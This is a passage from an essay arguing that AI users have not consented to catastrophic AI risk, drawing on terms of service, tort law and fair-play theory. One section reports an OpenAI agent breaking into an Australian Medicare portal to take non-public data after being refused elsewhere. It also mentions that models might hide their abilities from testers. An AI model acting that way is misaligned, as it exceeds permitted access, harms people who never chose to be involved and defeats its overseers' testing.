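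If Maya's use of AI gave companies permission to expose her to the danger, she should be able to withdraw that permission by cancelling her subscription, just as a patient can change her mind before an operation. But the day after she cancels, the companies will still expose her to the same danger. They never depended on her permission, and neither she nor they could treat her subscription as a way of giving or refusing it.

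### What the terms of service say

The terms of service for AI products contain wording close to "enter at your own risk", which gives the argument from consent some support. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree that they use the service's outputs at their sole risk. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) put all use of the service at the user's own risk, including actions that the AI takes on the user's behalf. Google provides its services without warranties and warns users not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice.

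Under the terms, the user accepts that answers may be wrong or offensive, that the service may fail, and that an action may not work as she intended. None of the three companies' clauses on risk and liability mentions extinction, loss of control over AI, or dangers from unreleased models. OpenAI's clause is about what users do with outputs, so it covers Maya if she runs faulty code that the assistant wrote, but not if an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory.

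Anthropic's disclaimer of liability is broader. It covers damages of every kind "in any way related to" the service, even if the company could have foreseen them. A lawyer might argue that this includes a catastrophe caused by the consumer product, but would find it much harder to argue that it includes one that began while the company was training a later model.

All three companies also limit how much they would have to pay a user if they were liable. The limits below would apply to someone who has paid $20 a month for at least a year.

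| Company | Limit on liability | Free user | Paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 or 6 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $200 | $240 |

These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's terms don't limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

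Agreeing to a limit on compensation doesn't give permission to cause the harm. If a courier's terms limit compensation for a lost parcel to $100, the sender hasn't allowed the courier to throw the parcel into a river. And if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim any compensation.

The companies say little about harm to other people, who are outside the contract. Anthropic requires consumers to cover its losses from claims related to their use of the service, while OpenAI and Google require something similar only from businesses and organisations. A clause like this can settle whether Maya or Anthropic ends up paying a stranger who has a claim, but it can't show that the stranger agreed to anything.

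*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a wider study, found similar terms elsewhere. It analysed the terms that six AI services offered to consumers in the European Union (EU) in November 2025. Two people independently checked each service's terms against a list of 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped settle their disagreements. All six companies made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability of their own. They also reserved the right to change the service without notice, so users may not know which model they will be using next month.

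Pandit and colleagues object that users can't control what they are liable for. An output depends on the user's request, but also on the model and the company's hidden instructions. No company explained how users could manage these, so a user who gets a bad result can only change her request and hope for a better one. People usually find it fairer to bear a risk they can reduce. A driver can slow down on an icy road, but a chatbot user has much less influence over what the model does, and none over how the company trains the next one.

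Most people don't read the terms. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research on this, and Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* calls it well documented. People can be legally bound by contracts they haven't read, since business would be difficult if anyone could escape a contract by not looking at it. But agreeing to unread terms is poor evidence of what a user was willing to accept. In a 2026 article in Dazed, Hester, a researcher of digital culture, says that consent "is being asked to do work it cannot do". That seems right about catastrophic risk, and reading the terms more carefully wouldn't help, because they don't describe that risk.

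### Assumption of risk in law

The legal doctrine of assumption of risk comes closest to the idea that users have accepted a danger. Under it, a person who knowingly and freely takes on a danger cannot claim compensation for the harm it causes. People can accept a danger expressly, for example by signing a waiver before a parachute jump. Otherwise, a court may infer acceptance from what they did, but only if they knew about the particular danger and had a real choice about facing it.

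A New York case from 1929, *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.*, shows both requirements. At a Coney Island amusement park, James Murphy stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt that made people fall over, and he fell and broke his kneecap. The judge, Benjamin Cardozo, rejected his claim because Murphy had seen other people fall and could have stayed off the ride. "The timorous may stay at home," Cardozo wrote. He added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been obscure, or so serious that visitors could assume someone had taken precautions against them.

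Catastrophic AI risk is very different from the risk of riding the Flopper, the amusement ride in *Murphy v. Steeplechase*. The dangers of AI are obscure to many users, and serious enough that people might well assume somebody has taken precautions. More importantly, people who are afraid of catastrophic AI risk can't avoid it by staying at home.

A person can know about a danger without accepting the risk. In the English case *Smith v. Baker* (1891), a workman was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew this was dangerous but kept working, and a stone fell and injured him. His employers argued that he had accepted the risk. The House of Lords disagreed, because a man may know about a danger and go on working without agreeing to bear the consequences of his employer's negligence. The same reasoning applies to the insurance clerk whose manager tells him to use AI, and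 to some extent to Maya. Knowing about the danger doesn't make her responsible for precautions that a developer failed to take.

Courts don't enforce every waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital made a patient sign away any claim for negligence before admitting him. The Supreme Court of California refused to enforce the waiver, partly because patients needed the hospital's services and couldn't bargain over its terms. California law governs OpenAI's and Google's terms, but a chatbot is less essential than a hospital, so a user couldn't be confident of the same result. A defender of AI who argues convincingly that nobody can do without it, however, strengthens the comparison with the hospital.

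### Liability that a contract can't exclude

The European Union has gone further than the California court for some kinds of harm. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies are liable if a defect in a product kills or injures someone, damages property or destroys private data. Under Article 15, they can't limit or exclude this liability by contract.

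Suppose a defective AI system gives a man instructions that lead to a fatal dose of medicine. If the directive covers the case, the company can't use a $100 liability cap in the terms he accepted to limit his family's claim. The injured person doesn't have to be a customer, so a passer-by could also claim if a defective AI system steered a delivery robot into her. An EU directive from 1985 also banned such contract terms, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under it.

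The directive doesn't make companies liable for everything an AI system does. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume some of this in difficult cases. Compensation may also be lower if the injured person was partly at fault. A model that escaped during training would presumably not be covered, because the company hadn't yet put it on the market. Like any law about compensation, the directive is also of little use against a danger that could kill everyone, since there would be nobody left to compensate.

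European lawmakers consider death and injury too serious to leave to contract terms, even when the person harmed chose the product and could have decided not to use it. This counts against the view that a user's agreement to the terms settles who should bear the risk of such harms.

### Reading acceptance from behaviour

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Someone could argue on this basis, without relying on consent or contracts, that people's use of AI shows they find the danger acceptable in return for the benefits.

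The engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure acceptable risk in a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer from accident statistics what risks people were willing to accept. He estimated how many deaths each activity caused per hour of exposure and compared this with its monetary benefit. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities by what participants spent on them, and that of involuntary activities by how much they contributed to people's incomes.

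Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. By that ratio, people who would accept a one in 1,000 chance of death each year for a sport they love would accept only a one in a million chance from a power station that was worth as much to them. Catastrophic AI risk is involuntary, like the risk from the power station, because no one can opt out of it, so Starr's finding makes it harder to justify.

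The defender might instead cite Starr's finding that the acceptable level of risk was roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit. A tenfold benefit would then make 1,000 times as much risk acceptable, which would cancel out the stricter standard for involuntary risks. If AI brings enormous benefits, people might therefore accept a great deal of danger. But Starr described this relationship as crude, and he derived it from ordinary hazards that kill only some people, so we can't learn much from it about a danger that could kill everyone.

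The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues criticised Starr's approach in a 1978 paper, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?". Market behaviour reveals what people find acceptable only if they know the risks and have alternatives. Drivers can't show that they want a safer car if nobody sells one, or if they can't tell which cars are safer. The method also tends to justify existing risks, because it assumes that any risk people put up with is acceptable.

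Fischhoff and his colleagues instead asked people directly. They recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles and nuclear power, and how safe each one ought to be. They generally thought current risks were too high. They were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr would have expected, but current risks showed little relation to the benefits.

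The group was small and probably more interested in public affairs than most people, so we can't infer from its answers what Americans in general thought. But the study shows that people can live with a technology, and even use it, while thinking it too dangerous.

The inference from behaviour fails in Maya's case even though she knows the risks. Suppose the coding assistant is worth $600 a year to her and costs $240, a gain of $360, but her subscription raises the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion by giving the company slightly more money. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth *V* dollars to her, the added risk is equivalent to losing *V* ÷ 10,000,000,000 dollars. She does better by subscribing as long as that loss is less than $360, which is true if *V* is less than $3.6 trillion.

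The figure of one in ten billion is only an illustration, but one customer's effect on the danger must be very small. All we can infer from Maya's subscription is that she wouldn't pay $3.6 trillion, which she doesn't have, to avoid a catastrophe. She could be willing to give up everything she owns to end the danger, and believe that companies have no right to create it, and still have a good reason to keep the coding assistant.

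## Whether exposure to catastrophe can be anyone's fair share

Maya's subscription doesn't show that she finds the danger acceptable, but the fair-play argument doesn't depend on that. The fifth neighbour owed eight days of work for a well he had voted against, and Maya could likewise have to bear a burden she would never have chosen. But even if AI services are a just cooperative scheme and she owes its other members something for what she gets, the defender still has to show that what she owes could be exposure to a risk of death.

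### Owing a contribution and losing a claim

Owing a contribution means having to do something for the scheme, whereas losing a claim not to be endangered requires nothing of a person but allows others to endanger her without wronging her. A volunteer firefighter owes it to her colleagues to respond to alarms, even though the work could kill her. She still has a complaint against an arsonist, and against a chief who sends her into a collapsing building to retrieve something trivial.

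The fifth neighbour's duty was to work. If he refuses, the others may criticise him and perhaps demand payment, but they don't gain a right to let the shaft collapse on him. The defender therefore needs cases in which being in danger is part of a person's contribution, so that someone who owes the contribution can't reasonably complain about the danger.

### Soldiers and vaccines

Military service is the best example of a fair share that includes serious risk. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) describes Alicia, whose country's armed forces defend it well and who must begin two years of service when she turns 18. Klosko thinks she owes this service, even though it might kill her. He also lists vaccine mandates among the public health rules that people should follow once their elected leaders have adopted them. Vaccines are very safe, but in rare cases they injure people.

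Several features make it plausible that these risks are part of a fair share.

| | Military service | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| The good requires the risk | Nobody can repel an invasion without putting soldiers in danger | Every dose carries a small risk, and many people have to take one to stop an outbreak |
| Public rules assign the risk | A law says who must serve | A law says who must have the vaccine, with medical exemptions |
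| The risk has limits | Alicia serves for two years | People need only a few doses, and trials show the likely side effects |
| Others share the risk | Everyone of a certain age serves, or a lottery decides | The rule covers everyone who can safely have the vaccine |
| Injured people get compensation | The state pays disability pensions and supports bereaved families | Many countries have public funds for serious vaccine injuries |

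These features seem to matter more than the size of the risk. Conscripts in major wars have faced far worse odds than one in a hundred, and many people still think the conscripts owed their service.

An army can't function without putting soldiers in danger, but Maya's coding assistant would work just as well if its developer never trained another model. Much of the catastrophic risk comes from the more powerful systems that companies want to build next. The same research may produce both her assistant and those systems, and the greatest benefits, such as cures for diseases, may depend on them. But fair play requires people to do their part in return for benefits they have received, and nobody has received those cures yet.

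Alicia's danger also comes with work that helps keep her country safe. Maya's exposure contributes nothing to anyone's chatbot, because putting more people at risk of death doesn't make a model better.

No public rule assigns the risk of AI. Klosko holds that a burden can be unfair because of who chose it. In one of his examples, Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the local trees, which pleases her, and then tell her to repay them by painting the firehouse red. In his view, this is unfair because the neighbours chose both jobs to suit themselves and she had no say, even if her job is no harder than theirs and the trees are worth the work to her. People exposed to catastrophic AI risk have also had almost no say in it.

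The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies need the collective consent of the population. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he argues that this would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of these conditions had been met. The White House accord that six AI companies signed a year later didn't let voters decide how much danger to accept.

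Alicia's service ends after two years, but nobody has set an end date or an upper limit for catastrophic AI risk. Häggström compares the situation to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but the report on the problem called further work "highly desirable", and those in charge went ahead without being certain. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 said that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own. The report also said that more research was needed, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

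Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. If he is right, developers can't show that the risk is below any particular limit.

Everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is the defender's best point, but soldiers share risk differently. If 100,000 conscripts each run a separate 1 per cent risk of death, about 1,000 will die and 99,000 will come home. If they all share a single 1 per cent risk, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all die, and otherwise they all survive. The expected number of deaths is the same, but only separate risks reliably leave enough survivors to look after the injured and bereaved. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the remaining governments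 might be able to compensate some of the victims, but no AI company could afford to.

Even when a risk has all five features, people often still have some claim against being forced to bear it. In 1905 the United States Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on Henning Jacobson, a Massachusetts pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination. The law let the authorities fine him but not vaccinate him by force. Many countries with conscription let conscientious objectors do civilian work instead. People who object to catastrophic AI risk have no comparable way to avoid it.

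### Paying in money or patience

Jacobson's fine was a penalty, but people have sometimes been allowed to pay instead of taking a risk. For part of the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to avoid serving. If Maya owes something, perhaps she too could choose to pay money, or she could contribute by accepting a longer wait for better models.

The philosophers Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown argue that people who owe a debt of fair play may often choose how to repay it. Klosko discusses their example of John, a runner whose neighbours clean the local walkways every Saturday. John refuses to join in, but he bakes the neighbours cakes every week, which they enjoy, so he doesn't seem to be free riding. If citizens may also choose how to repay the state for its benefits, then owing it something doesn't mean they must obey its laws. Tosi doesn't allow such substitutes,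 and would disagree about John if the neighbours had a rule requiring him to clean.

In the earlier *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, Klosko (1998) distinguishes having an obligation from having an obligation to do a particular thing. In Nozick's loudspeaker example, he argues, what a listener owes depends on how much she enjoys the broadcasts, and her neighbours have to take her word for that. Telling her how to repay them also reduces her control over her own life, and a small benefit may not justify this loss. The neighbours could threaten to shut the system down, but she can live without it.

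Nobody can live decently without law and order, so a threat to stop providing it is much more serious. Providing it also requires many people to follow a common plan. Klosko concludes that a scheme may set what people owe for indispensable goods, but that people may decide for themselves what to give in return for less important public goods.

In 2025 Klosko also discusses excludable goods. If Elvira wants to play her cello at a potluck supper instead of bringing a dish, the organisers may refuse, and she can then stay at home. A public radio station can't exclude its listeners, but they may decide what to give because the station can't show that its programmes are worth $10 a month to each of them. Alicia, however, may not make documentaries about the army instead of serving in it, because people need defence and the country might have none if everyone could make that choice.

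Alicia could answer that enough other people are already serving. Klosko replies that if the army needs only half of those eligible, a fair procedure such as a draft lottery, rather than Alicia herself, should decide who stays at home. He also points out that people, including the scheme's organisers, tend to overrate their own contributions and favour arrangements that suit them, so he would settle such disagreements by democratic vote. He defends voting because it treats people equally, even though voters can be wrong.

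This argument doesn't help an AI company that wants people to accept danger in return for its products. A chatbot is an excludable good, like the supper, so a company may set conditions for using it. But Elvira can avoid the organisers' demand by staying at home, which wouldn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe. If someone defending the company argues instead that AI is indispensable, like national defence, Klosko would require a democratic decision about the burdens. He would also ask what would happen if everyone chose for themselves how to return the benefit.

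Suppose every user insisted on paying an extra $10 a month for safety research and waiting two years longer for each new model. They could keep the AI they have now, but better AI would arrive later and cost more. By contrast, an army whose soldiers all made documentaries instead of fighting couldn't defend anybody.

The defender could object that spending more money and waiting longer would never remove the danger completely, so anyone who wants powerful AI has to live with some of it. But then users would owe at most exposure to the danger that remained after reasonable precautions. A conscript may have a duty to others to risk being shot by the enemy, but that duty doesn't extend to the extra risk he faces when his commander skips the reconnaissance in order to arrive first.

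### Hansson's right not to be exposed

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from people's rights not to be put in danger rather than from what they owe. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson 2000) criticises the practice of judging a risk by weighing its total costs against its total benefits. A polluting factory might benefit Sweden as a whole, while the people living next to it bear the health risks and get little of the money. Hansson thinks anyone who wants to expose a particular person to a risk has to justify exposing that person, not just the risk in general.

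Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right, since otherwise nobody would be allowed to drive a car. He then considers a series of rules for when it may be overridden.

1. A person may be exposed to a risk if somebody gets a greater benefit. This would allow people to exploit her for their own gain.
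2. She may be exposed only if she herself gets a greater benefit. This would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving does her no good.
3. People may also exchange the same risk. You may endanger me by driving if I may endanger you by driving, as long as we both gain from the arrangement.
4. People may exchange different risks too. I might live near a factory that makes something you use, while you live near one that makes something I use.

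Someone could gain slightly from the system in the fourth rule while bearing most of the danger. Hansson's 2003 criterion also requires the system to be fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it allows others to put a person at risk if the danger is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that also leaves her better off.

The defender could plausibly meet this criterion, because it doesn't require Maya's consent and it counts future benefits as well as past ones. Suppose AI would reduce her chance of dying early from disease by five percentage points while adding a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. She would be safer with AI than without it. But if slower development would bring most of the same cures with half the risk, the system works to her advantage only compared with having no AI at all.

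It is harder to show that the system is equitable, for the same reasons it was hard to call AI development a just scheme. The companies decide how much risk to take, and their founders and investors stand to gain the most from it.

Hansson's view may seem too hard on people whose ordinary activities endanger others. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) argues that people also have a right, within limits, to act in ways that impose risks. He distinguishes risks we can't generally forbid without restricting people's freedom too much from risks we can't generally permit without threatening their well-being too much. Imposing a risk that threatens well-being requires sufficient reasons. The risk from building the most powerful AI systems seems to be of this kind, since banning it would directly restrict only a few companies, while permitting it endangers everyone.

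### Reciprocal risks

The idea of exchanging risks also appears in theories of tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injuries. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that people should be able to claim for injuries caused by *nonreciprocal* risks, which are greater than the risks the victims impose in return. Two pilots flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither has to pay for a collision unless someone was negligent. But if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner has to pay even if nobody was careless, because the people in the house posed no danger to the plane.

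Fletcher explains the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* in the same way. A man built a reservoir, and its water flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The neighbour won, although building the reservoir was legal. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and their owners exposed one another to the risk of flooding.

AI developers racing one another are like the two pilots, and users may be in a similar position with other users. We imagined that Maya's subscription raised the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion, and other people's subscriptions presumably add about as much to the risk she faces, so she doesn't have much of a complaint against them. But compared with the companies, she is like someone in the house, because she poses far less danger to them than they pose to her. Reciprocity therefore gives some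 support to the claim that users should tolerate the risks they impose on one another, but not to the claim that they have no complaint against the companies.

Fletcher (1986) later summarised his view in two principles. People should be liable only for nonreciprocal risks, and they shouldn't be liable if they have an excuse, such as being unable to know about the risk. Companies whose leaders signed a public warning about extinction can hardly claim they couldn't have known.

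However, the theory only addresses who should pay after an accident, and a person may have to pay for the results of something she was entitled to do. It may also not apply to all activities. According to *The Domain of Torts*, tort law relies on reciprocity when an activity's benefits are purely private, but weighs costs against benefits when the benefits are public. The defender could say that AI's benefits are public, but we would then need a way to compare them with a risk of death.

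### The price of a 1 per cent risk

Governments often compare the costs and benefits of safety measures by using the value of a *statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. At that rate, the price of a 1 per cent risk of death is:

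0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

If AI were worth more than $100,000 to Maya over her lifetime, the defender could say she gained overall. Her coding assistant wouldn't be enough, because a gain of $360 a year would take about 278 years to reach $100,000. But an AI-designed drug that saved her from cancer could easily be worth that much.

One problem is that the $10 million figure, like Starr's findings, comes from ordinary risks and can't be scaled up to extreme ones. Scaling it up would put the price of certain death at only $10 million, but few people would agree to die for that amount. A 1 per cent risk is much smaller, but it is still 100 times as large as the risk we used to work out the price.

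The method works even less well when everyone shares the risk. A 1 per cent risk of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which would be priced at $800 trillion. That is several times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it.

An average also describes a one-off catastrophe badly. In Hansson's hypothetical example, compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300. About 100 fewer people would actually die each year, because chance evens out over many separate accidents. It can't even out if an event would kill everyone the first time it happened. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people averages out to 80 million deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or eight billion.

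Even when the method works, being able to price a risk doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. A government may use the $10 million figure to decide whether to build a crash barrier, but a driver who pays $100,000 into a pedestrian's bank account still isn't allowed to take a 1 per cent risk of killing her.

### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins his paper by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks you would obviously say no.

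Häggström compares this with the decision OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then faced about whether to release GPT-5. A new model could do much more good than saving five minutes, but Häggström thinks the possible harm increases far more, from four lives to about eight billion. The probability of disaster is also unknown, and unlike the taxi driver's passengers, the people at risk have not been asked.

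The defender could change the story so that everyone in the taxi has eaten poisonous mushrooms, and waiting for the bridge would give each of them a 5 per cent chance of dying. Jumping would then be safer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument for AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" in 2023 for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI development, and he put his own at 2 per cent. He argued that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten humanity.

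Aaronson may be right about the risk he should accept, but it doesn't follow that other people should accept the same risk. If Maya's Faust parameter is 0.1 per cent, Aaronson's higher figure doesn't show that 2 per cent is her fair share, any more than the neighbours' love of red paint showed what Clara owed. Häggström doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own, but he thinks the current risk is well above 10 per cent and far too high. He adds that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model.

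Aaronson's 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release. If OpenAI could take a 2 per cent risk with GPT-5, it and its competitors could take another 2 per cent risk with every later model. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*.

| Number of releases | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
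| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 66.8% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |

If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 per cent, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.058 per cent, or one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If the main uncertainty is whether AI systems of this kind would ever turn against people, the answer could be the same for every release, and the total risk would be much closer to 2 per cent than to 50 per cent. But a run of safe releases would be weak evidence for this if each model was more capable than the last.

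Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't show that it was right to take the risk, whatever the risk was. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, although there is a 50 per cent risk that the bridge will collapse. Most of us would think she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

### A risk that could end the scheme

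People can sometimes owe it to one another to face a danger that might kill them all. When a lifeboat crew goes out in a storm, the boat may sink with everyone aboard, but a member who stays in bed has still let the others down. So the defender can reasonably say that a burden can be part of a fair share even if it might destroy the whole group.

If the lifeboat sinks, though, people on shore can look after the crew's children and launch another boat, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do such things. Fair play depends on people being able to repay what others have given, as the fifth neighbour did by working for the people who had dug the well. Extinction would end the scheme and kill everyone who could repay those who had borne more than their share. It would also kill children too young to have used AI or to owe anyone anything for it.

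## What follows for people who never use AI

The defender's argument also has to cover non-users, people who do not choose to use AI services, such as children too young to use them. Its ninth step is that nearly everyone either uses these services or benefits from them in a way that counts as much as use. If that is false, the argument could show at most that some people have accepted catastrophic AI risk.

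### How many people use AI

OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so roughly six in seven don't use its products in a given week.

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South.

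Microsoft counts a person as an AI user after a single visit to any of 19 AI tools, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* (2026). That definition is generous, but the method still misses some users. It relies mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products, captures only part of the use on Apple devices, and lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

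About two-thirds of the world's people are of working age, so Microsoft's percentage comes to roughly one billion users, which is fewer than OpenAI alone has. Some of OpenAI's users are under 15 or over 64, and some may have more than one account, but Microsoft's estimate is probably still too low. Even if the true number were two billion, more than six billion people would not be using AI.

They have different reasons for not using AI.

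- *People without access.* Two billion people are offline, according to United Nations figures in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.
- *The uninterested.* A retired man may have a phone and a good connection but no use for a chatbot.
- *Refusers.* Some people could use AI and have decided not to, perhaps because they think it is dangerous.
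- *Children.* Some children use AI, but many are too young to, and a small child can't understand the danger or agree to it.

These groups overlap, and the figures don't show how large the last three are. Being online isn't always enough to use AI, either. Microsoft's researchers also blame a lack of electricity and basic digital skills for the gap between rich and poor countries, and AI models have tended to work better in English than in other languages.

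A person who refuses to use AI has the clearest answer to the claim that she accepted its risks, since she turned down the benefits. People without access were never offered those benefits. Parents can accept some risks on a child's behalf, such as an operation the child needs, but a father can't accept a risk of his daughter's death in exchange for his own use of a coding assistant.

### A danger that users can't accept for themselves alone

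A company can sell a chatbot to one person and withhold it from her neighbour, but a global catastrophe would kill them both.

Suppose ten of the twelve households in a block of flats let a chemist store explosives in the cellar, and he pays for their heating in return. The other two refuse and pay for their own. The ten may be entitled to risk their own safety, but they can't give the chemist permission to endanger the other two. An explosion would bring down the whole building, so he can't store the explosives there without endangering the households that refused.

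If every user on Earth signed a clear statement accepting catastrophic AI risk, those users might have no complaint against AI companies. But their signatures wouldn't allow the companies to put anyone else at risk, and the companies can't limit the risk to the people who signed. So even if all the earlier steps of the argument were sound, they wouldn't justify imposing that risk on non-users.

Buying an AI subscription isn't a vote on the danger, and people who don't buy one have no way to vote against it. This differs from the votes in which residents of a block often outvote one another, for example about repairing the roof. The two households can take part in those votes, and the building's rules limit what the majority can decide.

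### The agent in the Medicare portal

AI has already intruded, on a small scale, on people who had not chosen to be involved. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

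Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. It wasn't a product that customers had asked for or could have declined to use. Medicare covers Australians who pay for ChatGPT as well as those who have never used a computer, and neither group had any say in what the agent did.

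They couldn't object at the time either, because they didn't know about the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

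The incident fell far short of a catastrophe. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network. The incident was minor even compared with other Australian data breaches. In 2022, hackers took the personal and health claims data of around 9.7 million current and former customers of the insurer Medibank.

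Australia was also able to respond to the breach. Officials investigated it, set up a taskforce and complained to OpenAI, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Nobody could respond after human extinction. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe, but good evidence that people can't keep AI systems out of their affairs by not using them.

### What non-users receive

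The defender could reply that non-users benefit from AI too. Under Klosko's version of fair play, people can owe a share of a scheme's burdens without accepting its benefits, as long as the benefits are indispensable, worth the burdens and fairly distributed.

This doesn't apply to the AI services themselves, because they are excludable. Klosko doesn't think people owe anything for an excludable good they have refused, and a person who has never been offered an AI service owes nothing for it either.

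AI also benefits people who don't use it. Suppose Esther farms in Malawi and has never been online. AI might still have improved several things in her life, or might improve them later.

| Benefit | Does Esther receive it? | How would she manage without it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot | No | As she does now |
| A cheaper lamp from a factory that uses AI | Yes, if she buys one | She would pay more or keep her old lamp |
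| A malaria drug that chemists found with AI | Yes, if she takes it | She would take an older drug, which might not work as well |
| More accurate storm warnings on the radio | Yes, without asking for them | She would be in more danger during storms |
| A cure for ageing | Not yet | As everyone has so far |

The last column is Klosko's alternative test. Esther can easily explain how she would manage without the chatbot or the lamp. The drug could save her life, but it is an excludable good, and either she or her clinic has to obtain it. If somebody pays the manufacturer's price, she doesn't owe the drug's suppliers anything more.

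The storm warnings are the defender's best example. They are a public good, and Klosko's short list of indispensable goods includes protection from a hostile environment. Esther would probably fail the alternative test if she said she didn't need them.

But the warnings also have to be worth the risk she is supposed to accept in return. Suppose they reduce her chance of dying by one in 100,000 each year, or about 0.03% over 30 years. If AI development carried a 1% risk of catastrophe over the same period, that risk would be more than 30 times as large as the reduction.

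These numbers are only an illustration, and the defender could choose better ones, but the weather service presumably doesn't need superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to forecast storms. In arguing for the state, Klosko assumes that nobody could supply defence or law and order without one. To make a similar case for catastrophic AI risk, the defender would have to show that nobody could supply good storm warnings without taking that risk. Esther may owe a share of the weather service's costs, perhaps through her taxes, but she would owe it to the people who pay for the forecasts.

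The distribution isn't fair either, since all Esther gets in return for the danger is a better weather report.

Klosko bases people's duties on goods they have actually received. This makes it harder for a more ambitious defender to argue from the sum of AI's small gains, because that argument is mostly about the future. The claim would be that AI could eventually lower food prices, speed up research and improve medicine so much that nobody could sensibly say they would manage without it, roughly as has happened with electricity.

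### Bostrom's case for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case that everyone needs what AI might provide, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes. Superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

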